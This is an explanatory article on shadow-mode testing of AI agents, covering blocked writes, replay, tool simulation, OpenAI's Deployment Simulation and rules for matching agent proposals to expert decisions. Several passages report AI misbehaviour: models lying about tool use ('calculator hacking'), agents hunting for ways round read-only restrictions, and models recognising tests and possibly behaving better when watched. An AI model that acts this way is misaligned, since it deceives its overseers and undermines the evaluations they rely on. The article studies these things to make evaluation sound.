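# Shadow-mode evaluation of AI agents: comparing their proposals with expert decisions and sorting the disagreements

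## What is shadow-mode evaluation, and where does it come from?

Shadow-mode evaluation tests an AI system on real work before an organisation lets it do that work. The system receives the same cases as the staff and works out what it would do with each one, but its answers don't affect the outcome, and the people deciding the cases don't see them. The organisation then compares the two sets of answers and examines the cases where they differ. The carmaker Tesla has used the method for driver-assistance software, and hospitals use it for diagnostic models, usually calling it a "silent trial". A newer use is testing AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

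### The basic terms and the basic sequence

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to act. The agents discussed here run on large language models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus surrounding software that lets it work in a repeating loop. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) defines an agent more practically, as a system that interprets a goal, breaks it into steps, looks things up, calls other software, checks its progress, and returns or executes a result within set limits. This definition excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

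A customer of an online shop writes that her kettle stopped working 40 days after she bought it. An agent at the shop's refund desk can read the message, look up the order, open the returns policy, refund the customer's card and send her a reply. Unlike looking up the order, refunding and replying are *write actions*, actions that change something outside the agent. Editing the customer's record would be another. The agent's *proposal* is the action or sequence of actions it would have taken on the case, such as refusing the refund and offering a repair. The *expert decision* is what an experienced member of staff decided on the same case. The agent's *authority* is the set of actions it may take without a person approving each one. For example, a shop might let an agent issue only refunds under €20 without approval.

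In a shadow test, the agent and a clerk both receive the kettle case, with the same message, order record and policy. The clerk grants the refund without seeing any of the agent's work. The agent tries to send a refusal, but the software around it blocks the message and logs it. Someone then applies a *matching rule*, which defines when a proposal and an expert decision count as the same. A refusal and a refund do not match under any sensible rule. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases that match.

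The shop cannot tell from the mismatch alone who was wrong, or whether anyone was, so an *adjudicator*, an expert who did not decide the case, examines both choices. If the policy plainly covers faulty goods for a year and the agent missed the clause, the mismatch is an agent error. If the policy plainly stops at 30 days and the clerk was being kind, it is an expert error. If the policy sets 30 days for returns but doesn't mention faulty goods, the shop has found a *policy gap*. If the policy allows either a refund or a repair, and other experienced clerks would accept both, the agent's choice was a *legitimate alternative*. The test itself can also produce a mismatch, called a *false disagreement*, if the clerk and the agent had different information, for example because the clerk spoke to the customer by telephone and the agent had only the written message. After enough cases, the shop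 returns to the question of which actions, if any, the agent could now take alone.

### Benchmarks, review mode, advice and live release

Several other arrangements look much like this one, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

A benchmark is a prepared set of tasks with known answers. *AgentClinic*, for instance, places medical agents in a simulated clinic, where they question simulated patients, gather data and use tools to reach a diagnosis. The agents can act freely in the simulation, and their diagnoses are checked against an answer key. Shadow mode instead compares the agent's proposals with the decisions of a person, who may be mistaken, but it tests the agent on real work as it arrives. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* argues that in hospitals, data from shadow mode reflect the real mix of patients, the variation in how a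 hospital takes its images and the habits of the workplace, all of which older training data may miss. Replay falls between benchmarks and shadow mode because it runs the agent on recorded cases, which are real but not current.

In *review mode*, a person approves or rejects the agent's proposal before it takes effect. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that went through this kind of stage, called "copilot". The developers first trained a model on logs of human operators' actions and checked its predictions against logged actions, which is a form of replay. Operators then accepted or corrected each proposed step that could affect the customer or the company. Over one week, they accepted 92% of the agent's proposals to transfer a chat to someone else but only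 51% of the messages it proposed.

Those numbers are useful, but they are not agreement rates, because a busy operator may well accept a plausible suggestion that she would never have chosen unprompted. Shadow mode hides the proposal from her for this reason. Review mode is also riskier, because a bad proposal reaches the customer whenever the reviewer misses it.

Showing staff a system's recommendation or probability affects their judgement in the same way as asking them to approve its proposals. Staff still decide and act for themselves, but their decisions are no longer independent of the system's output, so those decisions cannot serve as a clean comparison.

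A limited live release, which engineers call a canary release, goes further than shadow mode. The organisation lets the system act on a small share of real cases and keeps a quick way to switch it off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on systems that learn by trial and error, calls shadow mode passive, because the existing controller still acts, and calls a test that routes some users through the new system active. It recommends shadow mode first for most safety-critical networks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, lists shadow mode and canary release as separate steps, in that order, but its table of release gates puts both into a single tier. This is unfortunate, because only the canary release exposes customers to the agent's mistakes, such as sending their money to the wrong account.

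Koch and Wellbrock suggest how a small company could move through these arrangements in a 90-day plan. Days 46 to 70 are for a prototype and shadow mode, days 71 to 85 for live work with human approval, and the last five days for deciding whether to continue. They call shadow mode the most important discipline of the plan and expect it to reveal missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations and the hidden work of correcting the agent. This is a position paper without field data, so the list is a forecast. The last item is odd because staff who never see a proposal spend no time correcting it, so that work can only appear once review mode begins.

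### Parallel running, Tesla and the silent trial

The idea is older than AI. When companies replaced clerks or old machines with new computers, careful ones ran both on the same input and compared the output, relying on the old system until they trusted the new one. This is called parallel running. J. Lyons and Co., a London catering firm, used it to test payroll on LEO, one of the first business computers. An experienced clerk needed eight minutes to work out each employee's pay and LEO needed 1.5 seconds, according to Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024). According to Caminer's memoir *Behind the Curtain at LEO* (2003), the applications team checked the program with pilot and parallel runs and pronounced it ready in the autumn of 1953. Good agreement with the old method was not enough for the chief comptroller, John Simmons, who kept the program in trials until early 1954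 because Lyons had no second machine and a breakdown would have left the bakery staff unpaid.

Disagreements were easier to settle in payroll than in later uses of the method, because a payroll has one right answer. When the clerk and the computer came up with different wages for someone, at least one figure was wrong, and anyone could find out which by working it out by hand.

Tesla brought the term "shadow mode" to wide public attention in October 2016. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that new cars would carry self-driving hardware, but that the system would at first only gather data on when it might have avoided or caused an accident if it had been driving. Elon Musk, the chief executive, hoped to show regulators a statistically significant amount of this data, after which "we can allow it to take action". Tesla later described the process in a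 letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018. Features run in the background "without actuating vehicle controls", and Tesla compares them with its existing driver-assistance system and with how people actually drive. Hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were doing this, and in the same reporting year Tesla tested no car in autonomous mode on California's public roads.

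Shadow mode let Tesla test its software in an enormous number of real situations without adding risk to anyone on the road. But Tesla was comparing the software with whoever was driving, and when the software differed from an ordinary driver, its choice might have been better or worse. An organisation that compares an agent with its experienced staff has a better standard, though it still has to ask how good those staff are.

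The method is most developed in medicine, where most of the careful published work on it has been done. In a silent trial, a model runs on current patients in the clinic where it is meant to be used, but the doctors treating them do not see its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, place this stage between developing a model and running a clinical trial in which it may influence care. Their own silent trial exposed a failure that earlier testing had missed. Their model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-out images from the original collection, it reached an AUC of 0.90. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is here the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one; guessing yields 0.50.) From August to December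 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions on new patients while the clinical team worked as usual. On those 523 kidneys, the AUC was 0.50, and at its chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

The main cause of the model's poor performance was the file format. The original images were processed JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. The researchers had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had obstructions on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. When they saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial. No test on the original collection could have exposed the fault, because every image in it had the old format. If doctors had been relying on the model, the fault would have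 led it to recommend surgery for every infant.

In this study, the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had an operation to relieve the obstruction. The ground truth therefore depended partly on surgeons' decisions, and the model's accuracy partly measured its agreement with them.

Despite such results, hospitals have no common rules for silent trials. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced an international consortium to write some, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI). They argue that hospitals use silent trials too seldom and too narrowly. Besides measuring how a model performs at a particular hospital, a trial can test data security, show whether the system fits the working day, help staff choose the thresholds between risk categories,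 and check whether the model treats local groups of patients fairly. It can even involve the patients. The commentary proposes guidance for "holistic" silent evaluations that cover this wider range of uses.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026), from the same project, found that practice was far from that. It searched three databases for work from 2015 to 2025, identified 891 articles and kept 75. These overwhelmingly reported technical measures of the model: the AUC, the share of its alarms that were correct, and the share of true cases it caught. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true of the patients on the spot, and those that did varied greatly in how thoroughly they checked. The trials also reported relatively little about the people involved, such as how staff would work with the system or what patients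 and other affected groups thought of it. Terminology differed so much between papers that they were difficult to compare. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures that "weren't clinically useful". McCradden, a co-author, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

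The same setup works well for testing agents: current cases, staff who cannot see the output, and a separate team that keeps the log. The measurements are a poor fit, because calculating an AUC requires a score for every case to rank the cases, and a refund agent that proposes refusing a refund and offering a repair doesn't produce one.

### From one prediction to a sequence of actions

The kidney model gave one number per image, whereas an agent on a support desk may read a message, search the customer's history, open a form, fill it in, write a reply and close the case. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* concludes that evaluators of medical agents have to judge the sequence of decisions and actions as well as the quality of any single response, and that errors have more ways to arise and spread. In *AgentClinic*, the diagnostic accuracy of older models could fall to less than a tenth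 of its original level when they had to work through examination questions step by step with a simulated patient. Newer models may fall less far, but a good score on single answers was a poor guide to how a model would handle a whole case.

An agent can look much better when the evaluator counts agreement by step instead of by case. If it matches the expert on 95% of individual steps, and the steps are independent, it will match on every step of a ten-step case only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

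In practice the sequences have often been short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 68% of deployed agents in its survey took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. Most of the teams it studied closely had also set the order of the work in advance. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), summarising the same research, adds that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. An adjudicator can easily read through five steps, but doing so for every case becomes harder as agents take on longer tasks.

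A second difficulty is that two competent people may do the same job in a different order. One clerk checks the order and then the policy, another checks the policy first, and the customer gets her refund either way. Borovkov and colleagues had this problem in their offline test, which for most types of action required the model's next step to match the logged one in every detail. Their model chose the right type of action 79% of the time and the exact action 65% of the time. Some of the remainder must have been mistakes, but a strict comparison also counts a valid but different step as an error. This "multiple paths problem", as they call it, is partly why the developers turned to operators' acceptance as a measure.

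The third difficulty comes from shadow mode itself. Suppose the agent, faced with the broken kettle, would first have asked the customer for a photograph, but the clerk refunds her at once. The agent's request is never sent, so its proposal stops after one step and nobody learns what it would have done next. A kidney model doesn't have this problem because its task ends once it has given its number. Borovkov and colleagues avoided this offline by showing the model the real situation at every point in a logged session and asking only for the next action. This allows a comparison at each step, but the model always continues from where a competent operator had got to, so it never has to deal with the results of its own earlier mistakes.

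## How can an agent work on real cases without changing anything?

When an agent decides to refund a customer for a kettle, something has to stop the refund before money leaves the shop's account. Engineers can put that barrier in the agent's tools, in its login permissions, at the end of its run, or around a copy of the whole system. The choice matters because the agent needs a response after each action, and a blocked action doesn't produce a real one.

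### Blocking, staging and copying

The first step is to list the agent's tools and what each can change. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for connecting agents to business software, gives every tool one of three labels. A "read" tool has no side effects, a "write" tool changes records within the caller's own area, and a "commit" tool does something irreversible or far-reaching, such as publishing content to every store. At the refund desk, editing the customer's record is a write and refunding her card is a commit, so a shadow test has to block both.

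The simplest way is to intercept the agent's calls to any tool that can change something. A programmer wraps each of these tools in a few lines of code. When the agent calls the refund tool, for example, the wrapper logs the time, the tool's name and the details of the call, then returns a made-up reply without running the tool. Katta's *Run Your Agent in Shadow Mode Before You Trust It With Production* describes a small library that works this way. Its made-up reply is empty unless the programmer chooses another, such as the status "ok" and the ID "shadow-00000". Katta warns that an agent whose next step depends on the reply may behave differently than it would with real tools.

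A wrapper covers only the tools it is applied to, so an agent that can also run general commands or send web requests can still reach the order system in other ways. With read-only credentials, the agent's login lacks permission to change anything, so the order system rejects a refund however the agent sends it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a strict version that the code-hosting company built for agents that do routine tasks in software projects. The agent runs in a sealed container without passwords or keys. Separate programs hold the keys and give it read-only access, and a firewall limits which websites it can reach. But read-only credentials alone make a poor test, because the agent gets an error message where a real refund would have gone through, and it may spend the rest of the run looking for a way around the restriction.

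Staged output avoids the error message. GitHub's agents submit their proposed changes to a buffer, other software checks them once the agent has finished, and a separate job with write permission carries them out. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a setting that skips the last step and shows a preview of each change instead. For a new issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks), the preview includes the title, text and labels. A team can stage one kind of change and let the rest go ahead, but a run that makes any real changes is no longer a shadow test.

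Under staging, nothing the agent creates exists until the run is over. SSW's *chain agentic workflows together*, a consultancy's guide to GitHub's system, therefore recommends splitting dependent steps into separate workflows. GitHub partly solves this problem with temporary IDs, which let a later proposal refer to an item that doesn't exist yet. The agent can propose an issue and then a comment on it, but it can't read anything the real system would have filled in. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documentation also cautions that the receipt an agent gets for a queued change confirms only that the system recorded the request, which may still fail.

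The agent can get further if it actually writes its changes to a copy. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends using a spare repository as a temporary target when previews are not enough. (GitHub calls only this step "shadow evaluation", which is narrower than the usual meaning.) Previews are enough for reviewing the agent's judgement, but writing to the spare repository also shows whether the agent has the right permissions and whether simultaneous runs create duplicates.

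Copying a large system for every case would be slow, so engineers use copy-on-write, in which the copy starts by sharing every file with the original. As *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) explains, the system makes a private version of a file only when the agent first changes it, and sends the agent's later reads and writes to that version. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a system that can then merge the changes into the original or discard them, and a shadow test always discards them.

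The copy must also include everything the agent touches. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out that copying only the database leaves the agent's program with stale data in memory, while copying only the program lets its changes leak into the real database. Some things can't be copied, however. *Cordon* (2026), a system for undoing agents' actions, can roll back local changes but can only delay, audit or compensate for messages and network requests. The shop can duplicate its order database but not the bank, the courier or the customer, so something has to simulate their replies.

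### Live shadowing and replay

With the barrier in place, a team can run the agent on cases as they arrive, which is live shadowing, or replay recorded ones. Live shadowing needs no reconstruction, since the agent sees the orders, stock levels and policy as they are that day. Its weakness is that the agent and the clerk may read the record at different times. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with real write access and notes that a record may change after an agent reads it and before it acts. In live shadowing such changes are almost certain, because a clerk is working on the same case. If the agent opens the kettle order a minute after the clerk has refunded it, the agent finds the answer in the record. If the agent finishes at once and the clerk waits for the customer's second message, the clerk decides with more information.

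The remedy is to give the agent the records as they stood when the clerk opened the case, and to log which version of each record it read. GitHub's rollout guide also recommends saving each prediction when the agent makes it, because piecing it together from logs later is unreliable.

Replay removes the race with the clerk and lets a team run two versions of an agent on identical cases, but someone has to reconstruct each case as it was. A careful replay restores the starting state, repeats every recorded action up to the point of interest, and checks that each one produces the recorded result before the agent takes over. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding the step that made a run fail, requires every result to match byte for byte before it changes anything. *ControlScope* (2026) compares calls, results and final files, allowing for differences in file timestamps. Such checks are far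 from universal. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) surveys replay methods and finds that some, including REFLECT, don't report how faithfully they restored the run.

A tool may fail in replay only because the customer's ID is missing from the rebuilt database. To prevent this, *MCP-Persona* (2026) infers from each real run what state must have existed before it, and loads that state into the simulator.

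The snapshot should also include the policy. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a customer-service agent for a food-delivery company whose rules change often, and they judge each past failure against the rules in force at the time. If the shop replayed its March cases with its June returns policy, the agent and the clerk would disagree on every case whose outcome the new rules had changed, though neither would have made a mistake.

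### When the first action never happens

Suppose the shop's policy prefers a repair if a workshop can finish it within 14 days, and otherwise grants a refund. An agent with full powers would handle the kettle in five steps:

1. Open a repair ticket. The order system assigns a workshop.
2. Read the ticket to find out which workshop it is.
3. Look up that workshop's waiting time.
4. Book a courier if the wait is 14 days or less. Otherwise cancel the ticket and refund the customer.
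5. Email the customer.

In reality the system would have picked a workshop with a three-week wait, so the agent would have refunded the customer, as the clerk did.

In the shadow test, the wrapper blocks the first step and returns "ok" with an invented ticket number. When the agent looks up the ticket and finds that it does not exist, it might open a second ticket, guess a workshop or hand the case to a person. If it hands the case over, the log shows an escalation where the clerk gave a refund, which is a false disagreement. A simulated reply can distort the comparison just as badly. If a second model invents a workshop with a six-day wait, the agent books a courier, and the log shows a repair. The agent followed the policy correctly given the invented reply, but the real ticket went somewhere else.

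Only the proposal to open a ticket rests on real information. The team can trust the log up to and including the first blocked write, but everything after that depends on whatever replaced the missing result. This matters little when the agent reads everything first and writes once at the end, but it matters a great deal when the agent's first step is to ask the customer a question.

A copy of the order system would fix the problem in the kettle case if it included the software that assigns workshops. There are two remedies for anything outside the copy.

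### Asking for the next action, or simulating the rest

One remedy is to ask the agent only for the next action at each point in the expert's real history, as Borovkov and colleagues did offline. Every proposal is then based on events that actually happened.

*GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate apps by tapping and typing, explains that such a test can mislead because a small early mistake in live use takes the agent to screens that the expert's record barely covers, where it has not learned to recover. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect for phone-operating agents by comparing scores from recorded tasks with success on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks that agents carry out on a running system. When agents were given the expert's history at each step, their scores had an R² of 0.470 with live success, accounting for about 47% of the variation between models.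 When the history kept the agent's own actions and reasoning, and the test stopped at the first mismatch with the expert, R² rose to 0.934. The researchers designed the second score themselves, and their own model does well on it, but the gap is large.

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, describe a test that keeps the agent's own history for as long as it matches the expert's. When the agent's step differs, the test records the mismatch, substitutes the expert's step and continues. Across six models, this tracked AndroidWorld results better than the ordinary score did, though the researchers call it an approximation and no substitute for live testing. The method suits shadow mode because it needs only recorded cases and still yields a proposal at every step, but it can't show where the agent's own path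 would have led.

The other remedy lets the agent continue and uses a second model to simulate the tools, and often the customer as well. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, did this for a card-support agent at Nubank, a large digital bank. Their software intercepted the agent's tool calls and returned invented results. These had to stay consistent within a conversation, so a record could change between lookups only if the agent had acted on it. Harmless lookups, such as searches of the help pages, could still use the real tools. The simulated customers wrote too much. Only 22% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. Seven of the bank's experts read 100 conversations without being told which were simulated, and they recognised 35 of the 50 simulated ones.

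For four released versions of the agent, failure scores in simulation and in production had a correlation of 0.74. Four versions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the simulation did identify the best and the worst. Nubank uses the simulation to choose candidates for live trials and does not try to reproduce production figures exactly. The bank acknowledges that simulation does not test the systems behind the tools.

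Models are much better at imitating a tool's reply than at keeping track of what the tool would have changed. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models of early 2026 a tool's code, the full state of the system and a call, and asked for the reply and the new state. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 25% of the time when it changed something. The scoring was strict, and some changes, such as the exact time on a record, are impossible to predict. But the errors were hard to notice. On calls that changed three or more items, four of the models still gave a perfectly correct reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. At the refund desk, a simulated bank might confirm the refund and then, two steps later, show the old balance.

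How much this matters depends on the question. *Gecko* (2026) had a model judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The model recognised 96.7% of successful runs made with real tools and 91.3% of those made with simulated ones, and it was equally good at spotting failures in both. Simulation therefore affects a rough verdict on the whole run less than it affects the details. Jiang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having ordinary software maintain the simulated accounts, so a refund counts only if the simulated order changes, regardless of what the agent writes.

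*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) recommends using both kinds of test, because an odd turn in a fully simulated conversation might be the fault of either side. A shadow test can also use both. The team should compare the agent's next action on the real record with the expert's decision. The simulated steps after that are useful for finding faults, such as an agent that refunds twice, but they shouldn't count towards an agreement rate because they depend partly on events the simulator generated.

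### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, which uses the next-action method to estimate how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports an analysis of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held with four GPT-5 series models between August 2025 and March 2026.

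The software picks a random user message from a conversation with an existing model and deletes everything after it, and the new model writes the next response. An automated audit then searches the responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, while another model with fixed instructions counts the familiar kinds. The share of responses that show a given behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, OpenAI runs the same count on real conversations with it and checks how far off the forecast was.

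The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tools and producing disallowed sexual content. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the software and revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

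OpenAI's usual tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The simulation predicted better than these tests whether a behaviour would become more or less common. It got the direction right for 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 for the usual tests. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation, which did better in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation did better in 8. It is therefore most useful when rates have changed, but nobody knows beforehand whether they have.

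Williams and colleagues also worked out where the forecast errors came from. A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real service, or because people ask the new model for different things than they asked the old one. To measure the first effect, they ran GPT-5.4 in the simulated environment on conversations from its own release and compared the result with its real behaviour there. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so any gap had to come from the environment. To measure the second, they compared GPT-5.4's behaviour on its own conversations with its behaviour on those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, both in the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

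The worst actual forecast was off by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a much closer figure, 11.0. The researchers blame the environment for most of this error. They suspect the main fault was generating responses with different software from the live service, which they say they have since corrected. Although the method badly misjudged how common calculator hacking was, it would have revealed the behaviour before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, according to a retrospective test.

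Any team with an agent already in service can check the shadow environment by running that agent through the shadow test and comparing the results with what it does live. ReplayRCA has a similar control for single runs. Before attributing a better outcome to a changed action, it replays the agent's original action in the same way, in case restarting the run alone changed the result.

Deployment Simulation compares models with each other and with what later happens in production. No expert decides the same cases, so its forecast of a model's behaviour can be accurate even if an experienced person would reject the model's answers. The refund desk could use the same procedure by cutting each case off just before the clerk's decision and asking the agent for its own. But OpenAI's results don't show how often the agent and clerk would agree. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours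 that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

Chat conversations are easier to test because one response usually completes the turn. An agent that writes software may make hundreds of tool calls on one task, and giving an unreleased model live access would risk the damage the test is supposed to predict. For these agents, OpenAI combined the two remedies. It took about 120,000 runs of its coding agent, Codex, from its employees' work and kept the real history of each run up to the last request. GPT-5.5, then unreleased, carried out that request while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses.

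The simulator had four aids:

- **The original run.** If the new agent made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the same result, including failures such as a service that was briefly down.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator could run many commands for real on this copy.
- **A database of past tool calls and replies.** This showed what each tool's output normally looks like.
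- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator could look up what a live service would probably have returned.

To test how realistic the result was, the researchers showed another model, based on GPT-5.4, the beginning of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

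A simulation can look real without being correct. EnvSimBench found replies that were perfect even though the state behind them was wrong. The judge was also built on the same model that played the tools, so it may miss that model's errors. The researchers acknowledge that the original run helps less when the new agent takes a very different path, which is where the interesting disagreements in a shadow test occur. Better evidence comes from running GPT-5.4 itself through the simulation, where it misbehaved at rates close to those in its real work, "just about, within error bars" in OpenAI's words.

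A refund desk has an equivalent of each aid. The clerk's record of the case can take the place of the original run, and a dated copy of the order database can take the place of the old code. The shop also has past replies from its courier and bank, and probably a login that can track parcels but not book them.

### Reads, leaks and private data

A test can do harm even when every write is blocked, because some lookups have side effects. Opening a message can flag it as read, so that a clerk who relies on the flag overlooks it. Some credit checks appear on the applicant's file, where other lenders can see them. A web request can carry data out of the company in its address, which is one reason GitHub puts a firewall around even those agents that have no write access. The team therefore has to check what each lookup does before allowing it, even for an agent that only reads. Someone should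 also compare that agent's answers with an expert's, so Katta goes too far in advising teams to skip shadow mode for such agents because "there is nothing to shadow".

Recorded cases, by contrast, contain too much information. A closed ticket may include the clerk's closing note, the refund and the customer's thanks, and an agent that reads any of these is copying the clerk's decision. Every source the agent can search needs the same cut-off time as the conversation. This includes the order record, which may otherwise show today's status, the customer's later orders, and any help page that someone rewrote because of the case. A tool simulator with access to the original run also needs monitoring, because its responses could reveal information that only emerged later.

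Replay also puts old customer data to a new use. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow their data to improve its models, automatically removed account details and identifying information, and published only totals. It left out temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files. Each exclusion made the sample less representative of all ChatGPT traffic, and Williams and colleagues say that their rates best describe the filtered traffic. A shop that strips names and addresses from its cases may also remove information the clerk used to decide, such as the address. The log needs protection too, because a wrapper that records the details of every blocked email will store customers' addresses and complaints.

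### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test, so its test results could be a poor guide to how it behaves in real work. Williams and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 could tell the difference by giving it complete conversations and asking whether each was real use or an evaluation. It classed 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.12% of those from Deployment Simulation and between 98.9% and 100% of those from traditional evaluations. The signs of a test were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

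The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. They found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in almost 27% of tests designed to tempt a model into scheming.

This is one of the best arguments for using real cases, but the figures come from chats in which the model wrote a single response. An agent in a shadow test sees more of the system around it, including clues that it is being tested, such as a ticket number like "shadow-00000" or a ticket that disappears as soon as the agent looks it up. A team can repeat OpenAI's check on its own logs by mixing shadow runs with live ones and asking a model to identify the shadow runs. The live runs can come from an earlier version of the agent or a later limited release.

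## When do a proposal and an expert decision count as the same?

For every case, a shadow run records both what the clerk did and what the agent would have done. The two rarely match at every step, so the shop has to decide which differences matter. That choice can change the agreement rate by many percentage points.

### Five things to compare

Suppose the customer's kettle cost €39 and delivery cost €4.95. The clerk refunds €43.95 to the customer's card and then emails her. The agent proposes to email her first and then refund €39 to the same card.

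| What the shop compares | Clerk | Agent | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Refund | Refund | Yes |
| Action with its details | €43.95 to her card | €39 to her card | Only if the rule tolerates a €4.95 difference |
| Order of steps | Refund, then email | Email, then refund | No |
| Resulting state | Order closed, €43.95 paid | Order closed, €39 paid | Only with the same tolerance |
| Stated reason | Faulty goods | Faulty goods | Yes |

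Suppose that out of 100 cases, 80 match in every row, 12 are like this one, and in the other 8 the clerk and the agent reach opposite decisions. The agreement rate is 92% if the shop compares only final decisions and 80% if it requires every row to match. An agreement rate therefore means little unless the shop also states its matching rule.

Final decisions are the easiest to compare, but comparing them alone misses details that can do harm. A hospital that compares only the choice of drug would count a tenfold overdose as agreement, and a shop that compares only the decision to refund would miss a refund sent to a stranger's card. Qu and colleagues score agents that operate phones on how often they pick the right type of action, such as tapping or typing, and on how often they also get the details right. For one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the second score was 9 to 24 points lower than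 the first, depending on the set of tasks.

The tolerance should differ from field to field. The shop might allow no difference in the recipient, a euro or two in the amount, and considerable variation in the wording of an email. Wording is the hardest to compare automatically. When training its models, *GUI-Libra* accepts typed text if its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the expert's text, is above 0.5. That may be adequate for a search query, but "refund approved" and "refund not approved" score 0.8, so they would count as a match despite their opposite meanings.

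The order of steps matters only where one step depends on another, as when a clerk must confirm a caller's identity before reading out an address. A matching rule can list the few dependencies in the policy and otherwise ignore order.

Comparing the resulting state avoids the question of order. Since a shadow test makes no real changes, the shop applies the clerk's actions and the agent's actions to separate copies of the order database and compares the results, leaving out timestamps and ticket numbers. This comparison can still give the wrong result. In some tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, the text check accepted a legitimate alternative, while the database check penalised the agent for changing any record at all (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, *Beyond Task Completion*, 2026). The final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. *Where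 Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tracks the state after every step of web tasks and finds that agents with similar final success rates fail in quite different ways.

Comparing stated reasons helps identify decisions that match by luck. If the clerk refuses a refund because the customer dropped the kettle, and the agent refuses because it misread the purchase date, they may disagree on the next case. However, someone has to read the reasons, and many clerks record none. An agent's explanation may also differ from how it actually reached its decision, so a good explanation is weaker evidence than a log of what the agent looked up.

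### Why exact step matching penalises valid routes

The best measurements of how much the matching rule matters come from agents that operate phones and websites, because researchers can score the same agent against a recording and then run it live. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) scored one agent running on GPT-4.1 in four ways on the same 105 phone tasks. The agent passed 16% of the tasks when every step had to match a single recorded route, and 34% when the test accepted any action from a list of valid ones. In live runs, automatic checks of the final state gave a success rate of 31%, and three human judges who reviewed the full runs put it at 32%, so exact matching missed about half of the agent's successes.

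Phone apps offer many ways to do the same thing. Someone booking a flight can tap the search button, type a destination or open a page of suggested trips. Across 508 tasks in 66 apps, Im and colleagues found an average of 2.95 valid actions at each step. To list these actions, they had two language models suggest some and asked people to add missing ones and delete bad ones. Three annotators then checked each step and decided by majority vote. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older users, instead merges several people's recordings of a task into one map of screens and lets the agent take any recorded path to the end. It also accepts a tap within 50 pixels of the recorded one.

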